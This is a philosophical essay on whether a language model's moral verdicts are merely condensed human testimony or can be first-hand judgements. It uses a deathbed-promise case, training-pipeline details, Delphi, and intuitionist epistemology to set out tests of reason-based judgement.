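# Whether a trained model's moral verdicts are condensed human testimony or first-hand moral judgement

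## The question, and how a language model comes to give moral verdicts

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing and then produces text. People ask these programs moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or whether eating meat is wrong, and usually get a verdict with some reasons. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what these verdicts are. On the testimony view, they only restate, in condensed form, what people have said about morality. Opponents can accept that the model learned from people and still hold that it might make first-hand judgements, meaning judgements that rest on the reasons for them, wherever the person or system first learned those reasons.

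One case illustrates the disagreement. A woman promised her dying mother never to open a certain letter. Years later she learns that the letter contains evidence that would free an innocent prisoner and that can't be obtained any other way. She asks a language model what she ought to do.

The familiar words in her story favour leaving the letter shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) counts the duty to keep promises among the most widely shared moral judgements, and a deathbed adds solemnity. On AskPhilosophers (2010), a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, one reader wrote that breaking a promise to someone who has died is normally wrong even if nobody gains from keeping it. The reader thought it right to break the promise if keeping it would greatly harm someone, but was unsure where to draw the line, since a dead person suffers no harm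 to weigh against harm to the living.

The strongest reason in the woman's case favours opening the letter, because an innocent person is in prison and she can end that. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He would think himself justified in breaking the promise. It would still count, because a promise creates what he called a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty opposes it. He thought that promises normally come before doing good, and give way only when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A deathbed promise is a serious matter, but it is comparatively trivial next to someone's years in prison. Ross also held that a verdict on a particular act is never more than a considered opinion,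 and he read Kant as allowing no exceptions to promises for the sake of relieving distress. So "open it" is the better supported verdict, though a reasonable person could still dispute it.

The case is useful because the wording suggests one answer and the reason supports another. A system that only reproduced the words that usually appear with "promise" would probably advise her to leave the letter alone. It is less safe to infer that a system is doing more than this if it advises her to open the letter, since people have also written a good deal about when promises may be broken, and a model could have learned that answer from them.

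### From a body of text to an answer

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Given the opening "A promise is a", the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If the actual next token is "promise" and the model gave it probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty. Nobody labels sentences as correct or incorrect moral claims during this stage.

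Commercial developers seldom publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole training run. The researchers pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code, mathematics and Wikipedia. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and chose the mixture they expected to score best on a set of tests. This greatly raised the share of science and software pages. Human writing about moral questions therefore reached the model through a filter built for other purposes.

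After pretraining came a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, and more than half of that text was synthetic, according to the team's table. Most of it was mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, so it probably taught the model little about morality. But it complicates the phrase "what people have said", because a model learns partly from the output of other models, which themselves learned from people.

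Before any further training, engineers call the model a base model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), base models treat an instruction as text to complete. Given the woman's question, a base model might continue with a second question, or with the next paragraph of a short story about her, instead of giving her advice.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example questions with good answers, and continues with preference training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the target in fine-tuning is a curated answer, while the target in preference training is a ranking of possible answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers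 train the first model to score well with the second. Human opinion enters the process again, this time from a much smaller group. *Large Language Models* (2026), a survey for engineers, lists a narrow and unrepresentative population of labellers as a main limitation of the method. Some newer training does not rely on human opinion. Ettinger and colleagues rewarded answers in mathematics and code that passed a check, but a moral question, such as one about a deathbed promise, has no answer key to check against.

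*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined how much post-training alters the moral content of a model's answers. The researchers saved copies of small open models at points during post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics. Another model, GPT-4o, classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Fine-tuning quickly set most of the stances. One model with three billion parameters became much more neutral about immigration when fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot. The probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it became hardly more neutral, and its support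 for immigration rose by 0.15. Developers normally use both collections to teach a model to follow instructions, not to shape its political views.

Preference training on standard data then moved the stances very little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same side and differed in style. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides, one common method shifted the stances strongly, but another barely moved them. They did not study what pretraining contributes, and a stance on immigration policy differs from a verdict on one woman's letter. Still, anyone who says that a chatbot's verdicts come from "human writing" has to count the few thousand or few hundred thousand examples that a developer picked, as well as the trillions of tokens of pretraining text that nobody read.

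Some researchers have trained models directly on moral verdicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a system that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. The testimony view fits Delphi better than it fits a general chatbot, whose developers did not train it on a list of moral judgements that large.

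When the woman types her question, the model produces its answer one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the first token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model then computes probabilities for the next token from the question and the answer so far. Suppose that after "You should" it gives "open" a probability of 0.7 and "keep" 0.2. She will most likely be told to open the letter, but another person who types the same words may be told the opposite. A single reply is therefore poor evidence of a model's verdict. Bhatia and colleagues drew five replies to every question and averaged them.

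The order of the tokens also matters. A short reply often gives the verdict before the reasons, so the written reasons cannot have produced the verdict, whatever the model's internal computation took into account. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of their model to write a long "thinking trace" before its answer. In that version, the text about the prisoner and the promise comes before the verdict and affects the probabilities for "open" and "keep". Reading the trace is not enough to tell whether it determines the verdict.

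### Testimony, intuition and understanding

Moral testimony is someone's statement that an act is right or wrong, offered to others as a ground for believing it. Curtis, in *Moral Testimony*, illustrates why philosophers single it out. If you ask a man why he believes it is raining, "a colleague told me" is an adequate answer, but the same answer seems incomplete if you ask why he believes that eating meat is wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls such a statement "pure" moral testimony when it comes without supporting reasons. Someone practises moral deference when he adopts a view simply because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for it.

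A moral intuition is a judgement that a moral claim is true which rests on considering the claim itself, not on inference or on another's word. You walk past a pond where a child is drowning, and a rescue would cost you five dollars to have your shoes cleaned. Most people who picture this need no argument, and no adviser, to see that walking on would be wrong. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, from whom this version of the example comes, compares intuitions with perceptions, which can mislead, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. (Many philosophers would call the intuition the appearance, and the judgement a response to it.)

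Moral understanding is grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and judge new cases. A boy who understands why it was cruel to mimic a classmate's stammer can explain why in his own words, see without help that mimicking a limp would also be cruel, and refrain from condemning a comedian who mocks his own stammer. Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities: to follow an explanation, to give one, to draw the moral conclusion from the reason, and to do the same in similar cases. People mostly acquire these abilities by practice, which is why she thinks testimony can usually pass on moral knowledge but seldom understanding.

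The woman with the letter could have any of these relations to the verdict that she should open it. A friend she trusts might have told her so. She might have pictured the prisoner and found the answer obvious. Or she might understand what the answer depends on, and so know that it would be different if the letter held only family gossip.

### Origin, basis and truth

Suppose the model answers "open it". One can ask where that verdict came from, what it rests on now, and whether it is true. Quite different evidence bears on each question, though people often confuse them.

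Origin is a matter of history. The answer lies in the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples and the people who did the ranking.

The basis of a verdict is what sustains it now. Roughly, a verdict rests on a reason if the model would no longer give the verdict without that reason. For example, if the user changed the story so that the prisoner was guilty and the letter trivial, and the model still answered "open it", that would be evidence, though far from conclusive, that the verdict never rested on the prisoner's innocence.

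The basis of a belief can differ from its origin. Ross describes a child who finds that two matches and two more make four, finds the same with balls on a wire, and by reflection comes to see that two and two must make four. The matches explain how the child arrived at the belief, but the belief no longer depends on them. Ross thought that people come to see the rightness of keeping promises in the same way. His child starts from experience rather than testimony, but the same change can happen when a pupil accepts a theorem on a teacher's word and a week later follows the proof. Bedke notes, following the philosopher Robert Audi, that someone can also believe even a self-evident claim purely on testimony.

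Whether the woman ought to open the letter depends on what she promised, who is in prison and how much each of these matters, unless moral truth consists in what people agree on, as some philosophers hold. How the model reached its verdict doesn't affect whether the verdict is true. Advice repeated by a parrot could still be good, and a careful thinker can weigh every relevant reason and get the answer wrong. A verdict based on moral understanding must be true, however, since on Hills's account nobody can understand why an act is right unless it is right.

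The testimony view answers the question of origin but does not by itself settle the other two. People often take it to, and the mistake is easy to make because in everyday testimony origin and basis coincide. If I believe it is raining only because my colleague mentioned it, her word is both the origin of my belief and its basis. For a model, the step from "learned from what people said" to "rests on what people said" needs a further premise, that nothing in training replaces the original basis with another. Concluding that the verdict is untrue, or true only by luck, also requires a premise about how reliable people's moral statements are.

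*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that many models answer moral questions in a consistent and strikingly similar way, as if they followed nearly stable principles. It warns against treating this coherence as evidence of a moral faculty, because the uniformity probably reflects norms in the training text. The warning is fair, since shared text would explain the agreement whether or not the models had such a faculty. But concluding that they have none would mean inferring what their verdicts are based on from where those verdicts came from.

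How a model acquired a verdict is some evidence of what the verdict is based on. If a model's stance on immigration depends on whether its developers fine-tuned it on WildChat or Alpaca, that is a reason to doubt that the stance is based on anything about immigration. This doubt is much weaker for the verdict on the letter, unless someone shows that this verdict also changes with the fine-tuning data.

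## The argument that a model's verdicts are only human testimony

The case for the testimony view comes down to three premises.

1. Everything a language model has learned about right and wrong comes from human statements.
2. A verdict drawn wholly from other people's statements is testimony, however many statements it combines.
3. Testimony is not intuition, and it has no authority beyond that of its sources.

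On this argument, a model that tells the woman to open her letter has had no moral intuition about the prisoner, and its advice is worth no more than the opinions that went into it. A neighbour who asked forty people in her village what she should do, and reported that thirty said "open it", would have been useful but wouldn't have judged the matter himself. On the testimony view, the model is in the same position, except that it draws on the opinions of far more people.

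The remark about intuition supports the argument less than it appears to. Someone who compares what the prisoner is losing with what the dead mother could lose, and concludes that the letter should be opened, is relying on inference, not on intuition in the strict sense or on anyone's word. So a model could lack moral intuitions and still make first-hand judgements. If anything rules that out, it is the premise that a verdict drawn from others' statements is testimony. Accepting that premise means inferring a verdict's basis from its origin.

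### Models as cultural technology

The idea behind the argument comes from Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents. They see a model as a technology for using information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They compare it to a market price, which compresses a vast amount of detail about production into one number that a buyer can act on without knowing the detail. The compression is "lossy", meaning that some of the detail is left out and can't be recovered from the result. They say a model does something similar to text. On this view, an applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

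By the same reasoning, the woman is dealing with the people who have written about promises, prisons and mothers. Farrell and colleagues' examples are cover letters and prices, so applying their argument to moral verdicts extends it. The extension is small, because they hold that individual people create new beliefs and values, and that cultural technologies transmit and organise them.

Their thesis does not support every part of the testimony view. They write that prices and election results depend on what individuals know but go beyond it, and that models might find patterns in human culture that no particular person can see. A trader can reasonably think that the price of wheat contains more information than he has. Someone could therefore accept that models are cultural technologies and still hold that their output has some authority beyond its sources.

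Shalizi (2025), a statistician who co-wrote the joint article with three others, puts the position more bluntly than that article does in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. Shalizi describes a language model as a probability model of its training text. The model can respond to a prompt that matches nothing in that text, because it treats different-looking passages as similar and pools what follows them. Shalizi calls this smoothing, and notes that it also determines which distinctions have no effect.

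The answer to a moral question depends heavily on the smoothing. The woman's story resembles stories about honouring the dead and stories about people who withheld evidence, and the answer depends on which resemblance counts for more. When people judge a hard case well, much of what they do is notice which resemblance matters. Shalizi's description is true of a model whether it matches cases by their wording or by what is at stake, so it doesn't settle whether learning to predict text pushes a model towards the second kind of matching.

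A year later Farrell and Shalizi developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026). They call a model a coarse-graining of its text, a representation that keeps some features and drops the rest. Because developers fit models to do well on average, the models do worse in rare situations, and their answers may not show it. That ought to worry the woman, because people often write about deathbed promises but seldom about one that keeps an innocent person in prison.

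Farrell and Shalizi also grant that models can do more than store information. A model might explain, plausibly and in detail, how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to making ball bearings, even if senior officials had never written guidance on ball bearings. They add that it might give a radically different answer if the question were worded differently. If the model's explanation only restates what the strategy already implied, then a good deal of what judges do is restating too, since they also apply principles to cases the drafters never considered.

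### Borrowed meaning and the name nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, named this kind of view bibliotechnism. On this view, a model passes on meaning as a library does and creates none of its own. Lederman and Mahowald first defend it against the objection that models constantly write sentences nobody has written before, and it is unclear how a new sentence could borrow its meaning.

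Lederman and Mahowald begin their defence with a photocopier. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the word on a photocopy of the page, even if the page blew into a faulty machine by accident. The copy's meaning is derivative. They then imagine a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name drawn at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it has meaning because it inherits the meanings of its words and the structure of the original. They think large models do a more elaborate version of this. A model's output is intelligible because its training text was, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

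The defence also applies to moral verdicts. A program that replaced "letter" with "diary" in somebody's published advice would produce advice about a case that nobody had considered, but the advice would still be borrowed from the original author. A model's sensible answers to new cases therefore do not by themselves refute the testimony view.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise their own objection. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It described Marion Starlight, who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if, as seems likely, nobody had ever called him that. In a harder task, a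 model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe the picture using those names, so even the thing it referred to would be new. Lederman and Mahowald did not test how reliably models can do this, but assumed they could and asked what would follow.

A defender of bibliotechnism has to find a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. The user is one candidate, since she asked for a name. Lederman and Mahowald reply that if the same prompt had come by chance from a random word generator, "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. They also consider the model's makers, the people who rate its answers, and the reader, and find the reader the most promising. But readers can find meaning in marks that the wind made in sand, and those marks have none. It is simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. According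 to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

A moral counterpart of Marion Starlight would have to be a verdict whose support could not have come from anyone else's verdict. Suppose a model coined the word "shelving" for being so polite about a friend's request for help that the friend gives up asking, and then sorted fresh examples correctly. That would not be enough, because people already say that it is wrong to neglect a friend. A better candidate would be a condemnation of slavery from a model trained only on text by people who accepted slavery. Even that text would contain condemnations of theft and cruelty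 that the model could extend. The result would also be hard to interpret. Anyone can check Marion Starlight's biography against Robespierre's, but an original moral insight and a plain mistake look alike from outside, since both depart from what people have said.

Borrowed meaning is also different from borrowed support. A photocopy of a proof has only derivative meaning, yet it proves the theorem as well as the original does. So bibliotechnism could be true even if the testimony view is false. The testimony view could also be true if bibliotechnism is false, since models that have beliefs might still have taken all their moral beliefs from other people.

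This last possibility separates a strong version of the testimony view from a weak one. On the strong version, the model holds no moral views. Shalizi says that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and compares them to library card catalogues. On the weak version, the model holds moral views, but all of them are second-hand, like those of a man who got every moral opinion from his father and never examined one. Lederman and Mahowald's argument, if it succeeds, counts only against the strong version.

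The strong version also fits awkwardly with the word "testimony". A card catalogue doesn't testify, and it can't practise moral deference, which requires holding a view. If the strong version is right, the people who wrote the text are the ones testifying, and the model is a way to access what they wrote. The weak version is harder to refute because its defenders can accept everything that a model's behaviour suggests about its beliefs and dispute only what those beliefs are based on.

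### Delphi, the case that fits best

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* as a system that learned from a "moral textbook", their name for its collection of crowd workers' judgements on everyday situations. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), traces the approach to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of many cases. Delphi judged it wrong to kill a bear, okay to kill one to save a child, and wrong to kill one to please a child.

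On judgements it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without worked examples. The score measures agreement with those workers, so a perfect score would mean a perfect forecast of what those mostly American workers think. Delphi judged eating with the left hand in India to be normal, though people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on some 8,000 statements giving a particular group a human right, for instance that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or came from a region in conflict. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. A system whose only source was other people's words would plausibly go wrong in these ways, and it is easy to believe that Delphi's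 verdicts have no more authority than the people who supplied them.

Even Delphi doesn't fit the argument perfectly. With only 0.1% of the training judgements, or roughly 1,700, it already reached 86.9% accuracy. Guessing would score about 50% on a two-way choice, but much of the rest must have come from Delphi's earlier training on general text and then on common-sense questions. Judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what a live socket does, and that knowledge is not a moral opinion.

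Delphi also gives some verdicts that few of the crowd workers would have given. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi sometimes makes mistakes people rarely make, and give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query, where a person would weigh the jobs against the deaths. These verdicts don't reflect well on Delphi, but they do mean that "restating what people have said" is too simple a description, even of a system built to predict what people would say.

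Calling Delphi's output testimony is also odd because of how the output is worded. Delphi prints "it's wrong", whereas a pollster would write that most respondents call the act wrong, which can be true even if the act is innocent. Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict judgements, not to prescribe a moral truth. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the original paper, objects that a model that generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Both points seem right. The researchers built Delphi to forecast testimony, but a member of the public who asks it a question and reads "it's wrong" will take the answer as advice.

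### What else is in the text

Delphi's textbook consisted of verdicts. A general chatbot is trained on verdicts too, but also on much other material, including court reports, memoirs by people imprisoned for crimes they didn't commit, studies of what happened to their families, arguments about promises from Ross and his critics, and novels in which a character breaks his word and the author never comments. A model trained on this material has learned how prison affects people's lives from sentences that contain no moral claim.

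The first premise therefore has two readings. If "human statements" means statements that some act is right or wrong, the premise is false of any general chatbot. If it means anything people have written, the premise is nearly true (models also train on text that other models wrote), but the next premise then looks doubtful. A juror, for example, reaches her own verdict even though everything she knows about the crime comes from witnesses, none of whom said "guilty".

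A defender of the testimony view can answer that the juror brought her standards into the courtroom, while a model has only the standards it learned from the text, so the part that turns facts into a verdict must still come from other people's moral claims. This is the best way to defend the first premise, but it makes the premise much narrower, because human moral statements now have to supply only the connections between facts and verdicts. The defender must also explain why the juror, who learned her standards from parents and teachers, is in a better position than the model, which is the question the parity reply raises.

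Post-training adds other kinds of moral content. Farrell and colleagues mention tens of thousands of people who rate models' answers, and count their ratings as another human contribution. Shalizi concedes in a footnote that training on ratings aims to some extent at a different distribution from that of the training text. A model trained that way partly reproduces what raters preferred, so it is no longer just a summary of what people wrote. Shalizi adds that the raters may be using bots themselves, which would put another step between the user and the people whose judgements the model draws on.

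In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, developers write a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and revises it, and the developers then train the model on the revisions. Later the model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and those comparisons become the reward. The principles are human statements, so the first premise still holds in a sense. But if one principle is to avoid cruelty, and the model marks a sentence in its draft reply to a grieving son as cruel, no person has judged that sentence. The training signal comes from the model's own application of the word "cruel". Calling that signal human testimony assumes that the application adds nothing, which is the point in dispute.

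Written principles also change whose testimony the verdicts would be, because a few employees can outweigh a very large number of writers on the matters their principles cover. Farrell and Shalizi expect that developers could use the same technique to make Chinese models better at avoiding direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

### Does anyone tell the model anything?

The second premise assumes that learning from people's statements means receiving their testimony. One reason to doubt this is that people offer testimony to somebody, and nobody offered the training text to the model. The reader who wrote to AskPhilosophers about promises to the dead was addressing philosophers. He was not vouching for anything to a program that would process his words years later, and the program could not ask him what he meant.

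Edward Craig distinguished informants from sources of information, and Miranda Fricker took up the distinction in her work on testimony. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, quotes Fricker's definition, on which informants are "epistemic agents who convey information" and sources of information are states of affairs from which an inquirer may be able to glean information. A thermometer is only a source of information. People check its calibration, but they don't ask whether it is sincere. A witness is an informant, whom others can challenge, trust, or blame for misleading them.

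During pretraining, text is only a source of information. The training procedure gives the same penalty for failing to predict a sentence whether the writer meant it, gave it to a villain or wrote it as a joke. Post-training looks more like being told something, because raters and the people who write principles do intend to affect the model. Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, whose view Lederman and Mahowald discuss, think that human raters pass on a standard directed at the truth. Yet a rater who prefers one answer hasn't said why and may only have liked its tone, so rewarding the model for that answer isn't the same as telling it that the answer is right.

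Petruzella points out that people using a finished chatbot argue with it, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive, none of which they do with a thermometer. Petruzella admits that the evidence is partly introspective, but the behaviour is easy to recognise. If the strong version of the testimony view is correct, these users are treating the chatbot as an informant when it is only a source of information about other people.

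If pretraining isn't testimony, the second premise is false as stated. A defender can repair it by saying that a verdict based only on evidence of what people say is no better than testimony. It may even be worse, because a friend who tells the woman to open the letter takes some responsibility for the advice, while nobody takes responsibility for a pattern in a corpus.

However, the repair weakens the third premise. A hearer who relies only on a witness's word can hardly end up better placed than the witness, but someone who studies a mere source can. An auditor may discover from a firm's ledgers that the clerk was stealing, even though he took care that no entry recorded a theft. She learns this entirely from what he wrote, without taking his word for anything. Whether a model could discover moral truths from human writing in the same way depends on what moral truths are, and on whether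 the model reads the way an auditor does.

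## What makes a moral judgement first-hand

A five-year-old girl believes that 7 + 5 = 12 because her teacher said so, and she would have believed 13 if he had said that. A year later she lays out seven buttons and five buttons, moves three of the five to the seven to make ten, and sees two left over. If the teacher now confessed that he had been making up sums all year, she would trust him much less but would still be just as sure of this sum. Her belief came from testimony but no longer depends on it.

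Philosophers who study testimony make the same distinction. To isolate the problem of relying on someone's word, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* stipulates that the testimony must sustain the hearer's belief, not merely start it. By that standard, the girl's belief stopped being based on testimony once she had counted the buttons. In a later paper on moral teaching, Hills distinguishes transmission, which leaves a pupil with second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. Setting out the buttons and letting the girl count them is presumably propagation.

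The basis of a moral belief can change too. A boy accepts on his father's word that he shouldn't read his sister's diary, and sees why a few years later, when a classmate reads the boy's own messages aloud. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, points out that the father's word did him no harm. He had no understanding of the matter to lose, and it is probably easier to see why something is true when you already know that it is.

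A first-hand moral judgement can rest on facts learned from testimony. In an example Bedke quotes from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, it is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, yet someone could understand that claim perfectly and have no justification for believing it, for instance because she has never heard what smoking does. Nearly every parent learned what smoking does from someone else and can still judge first-hand, just as a juror can while relying on witnesses for the facts.

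### Self-evidence and appearances

Intuitionists hold that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. They have given the most detailed account of what a belief could rest on other than someone's word. Ross thought it self-evident that a promise creates a claim on the person who made it. He wrote that this becomes evident once a person is mentally mature enough and has given the proposition enough attention. Because he expected people to need this development, a history of learning does not count against self-evidence on his account.

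Robert Audi's definition, which Bedke gives as the standard one, is more exact. A proposition is self-evident if it is true and adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and enough to know it if one believes it on the basis of that understanding. The last condition matters most here. Suppose a brother and sister understand equally well what a promise is, and both believe the self-evident truth that promises bind. Only the sister believes it on the basis of that understanding, since her brother believes it only because his priest says so.

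Self-evident truths need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which puzzles most people until they think of surrogacy. Stratton-Lake's *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* credits Audi with the point that adequate understanding justifies belief without compelling it, so a person might understand a self-evident claim and remain unconvinced. That helps intuitionists explain moral disagreement, but the explanation depends heavily on what counts as adequate understanding. Philosophers who have thought about the same principles for decades still disagree about them, and as Bedke notes, whoever is mistaken doesn't seem to be making the same kind of mistake as someone who denies that a vixen is female.

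Instead of relying on self-evidence, Huemer (2005), in *Moral Knowledge*, starts from the principle that it is reasonable to assume things are the way they appear unless there is some reason to doubt it. Some appearances come through the senses or memory, and others are intellectual. For example, the claim that nothing can be entirely red and entirely green seems true when you think about it. For Huemer, an intuition is an intellectual appearance that doesn't depend on inference from other beliefs. One of his moral examples is that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. Philosophers dispute whether an intuition must be consciously felt or could just be an inclination to believe.

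Huemer separates the origin of a belief from its basis. He asks why, once he understands the claim that nothing can be both red and green, he is justified in affirming it, not how he acquired the concepts or came to understand the claim. His past experience of coloured objects can't be the justification. Nobody has seen an object that is both green and red, or one that is both green and a million miles long, yet only the first is impossible. And if you learned that nearly everything you had seen was a hallucination, it would be absurd to start wondering whether red things are sometimes green.

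By Huemer's standard, the verdict that the woman should open the letter is not an intuition, because it depends on other beliefs, such as that the prisoner is innocent and that no other evidence exists. The view that the United States should not have invaded Iraq similarly depends on beliefs about casualties and weapons. Intuition supplies the starting points and, he thinks, helps to weigh them. So a first-hand judgement may involve a lot of reasoning.

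### Three marks

These accounts imply three marks of a first-hand judgement. The judge keeps it after learning that their teachers were insincere, changes it when the reasons in the case change, and extends it to cases nobody has discussed.

Asking whether a moral judgement would survive learning that one's teachers were insincere applies Huemer's hallucination test to people. The test covers only insincerity about right and wrong. If the woman learns that somebody forged the letter, her verdict ought to change, because she has lost a fact it relied on. If she learns that her schoolteachers never cared about innocent prisoners and only recited what the school board wanted, the prisoner is still in prison. She might reasonably reconsider her verdict, since people who pretend about one thing may have misled her about others. The test is whether she still finds the reason for it when she does.

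A familiar way to test whether a verdict is based on a reason is to ask whether the judge would drop the verdict if the reason went. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, calls the theory behind this test the dispositional account. On another account he lists, a belief's basis depends on what the person would say in its defence. That would make first-hand judgement very easy for a chatbot, which can nearly always produce reasons on request. The dispositional test needs care when a verdict rests on more than one reason. If the mother had released her daughter from the promise the day before she died, the daughter could open the letter even if the prisoner turned out to be guilty, and her verdict wouldn't change until both reasons had gone.

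The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised a well-known difficulty. He imagined a lawyer who has conclusive evidence that his client is innocent, and recognises that it is conclusive, but believes in the client's innocence out of superstition. The evidence does nothing to produce or sustain the belief. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, report that the case has divided epistemologists ever since. Those who think the lawyer's belief does rest on the evidence will find the test too strict, but the strictness seems right for moral verdicts. If the woman opened the letter because her horoscope favoured it, and would have done the same for a guilty prisoner, she might understand his plight very well, but her verdict wouldn't rest on it.

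Hills's account of moral understanding includes the ability to extend a judgement to new cases. These cases must differ in something that matters, so replacing the letter with a diary is not enough. Suppose a scanner could read the mother's letter through the sealed envelope. Would using it break the promise never to open the letter?

### Four judges and one letter

Keeping a verdict after discovering that the person who taught it was insincere is evidence of first-hand judgement only if the discovery could have shaken the judge. A parrot trained to squawk "open it" will keep squawking after being told that its owner never meant what he taught it, but this shows nothing, because the parrot can't understand the news. It also keeps squawking when the prisoner turns out to be guilty and when somebody brings out the scanner.

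A pollster asks a thousand adults and reports that 720 of them would open the letter. If he learns that the respondents were joking, he rightly withdraws the report. If the prisoner turns out to be guilty, he has to ask again, and the figure will probably fall. His report follows the reasons only because his respondents notice them. If he is a good statistician, he might accurately predict from their earlier answers what they would say about the scanner. But he would still be predicting an answer, and his method gives him no way to discover that most of his respondents were wrong.

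A pupil might instead rely on her teacher's rule that a living person's freedom matters more than a promise to the dead. She says "open it", and when the prisoner turns out to be guilty she correctly changes her mind. A borrowed rule can therefore make a verdict respond to reasons, up to a point. But if the prisoner had died in his cell last year, nobody's freedom would be at stake, and she would say at once that the letter should stay shut, even though it would clear his name and his children would badly want to read it. The rule doesn't help with the scanner either. If her teacher confesses that he invented the rule to fill a lesson, she has no other reason to offer for her verdict. In a few years she may see what the rule was for and where it fails.

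The mature judge keeps both reasons in view. She thinks the promise still holds even though the mother is dead and nobody else knows of it. Ross imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise, and held that the lack of any effect on public trust would not by itself cancel the duty to keep it. If the prisoner is already dead, she finds the question much closer and may hesitate. In the scanner case, she asks what the mother wanted, which was presumably for no one to read the letter rather than for the paper to stay uncut. So scanning would break the promise too, and only the prisoner's situation could justify it.

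Her verdict is first-hand but still uncertain. Ross compared judging a particular act to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others, with no rule for adding these up. Real people are also less steady than she is. In an experiment Bedke describes, participants on average slightly disagreed with diverting a runaway trolley when the wording stressed the one death, and slightly agreed when it stressed the five lives saved. Bedke doubts that the answers measured intuitions, since the researchers asked only whether participants approved. Still, real people probably have the marks of first-hand judgement only to a degree, and a fair test would allow the same of a model.

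### Forgotten testimony

A fifty-year-old man thinks it plainly wrong to open a sealed letter against the wishes of the dead. He has no argument for this and feels no need for one. The claim seems true to him when he considers it. He has forgotten that his grandmother said so several times over dinner when he was four, after a quarrel about a cousin's will.

His conviction feels to him just like an intuition. But forgetting where a belief came from doesn't give it a better source. Someone who no longer remembers where she learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia still depends on whoever told her. Bedke relates a warning from the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick that familiarity can make current opinions seem self-evident when they aren't. McGrath suggests that self-evident propositions are those that seem true to someone, on reflection, because they are true. If the man's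 claim seems true to him only because of what his grandmother said, it doesn't meet that condition.

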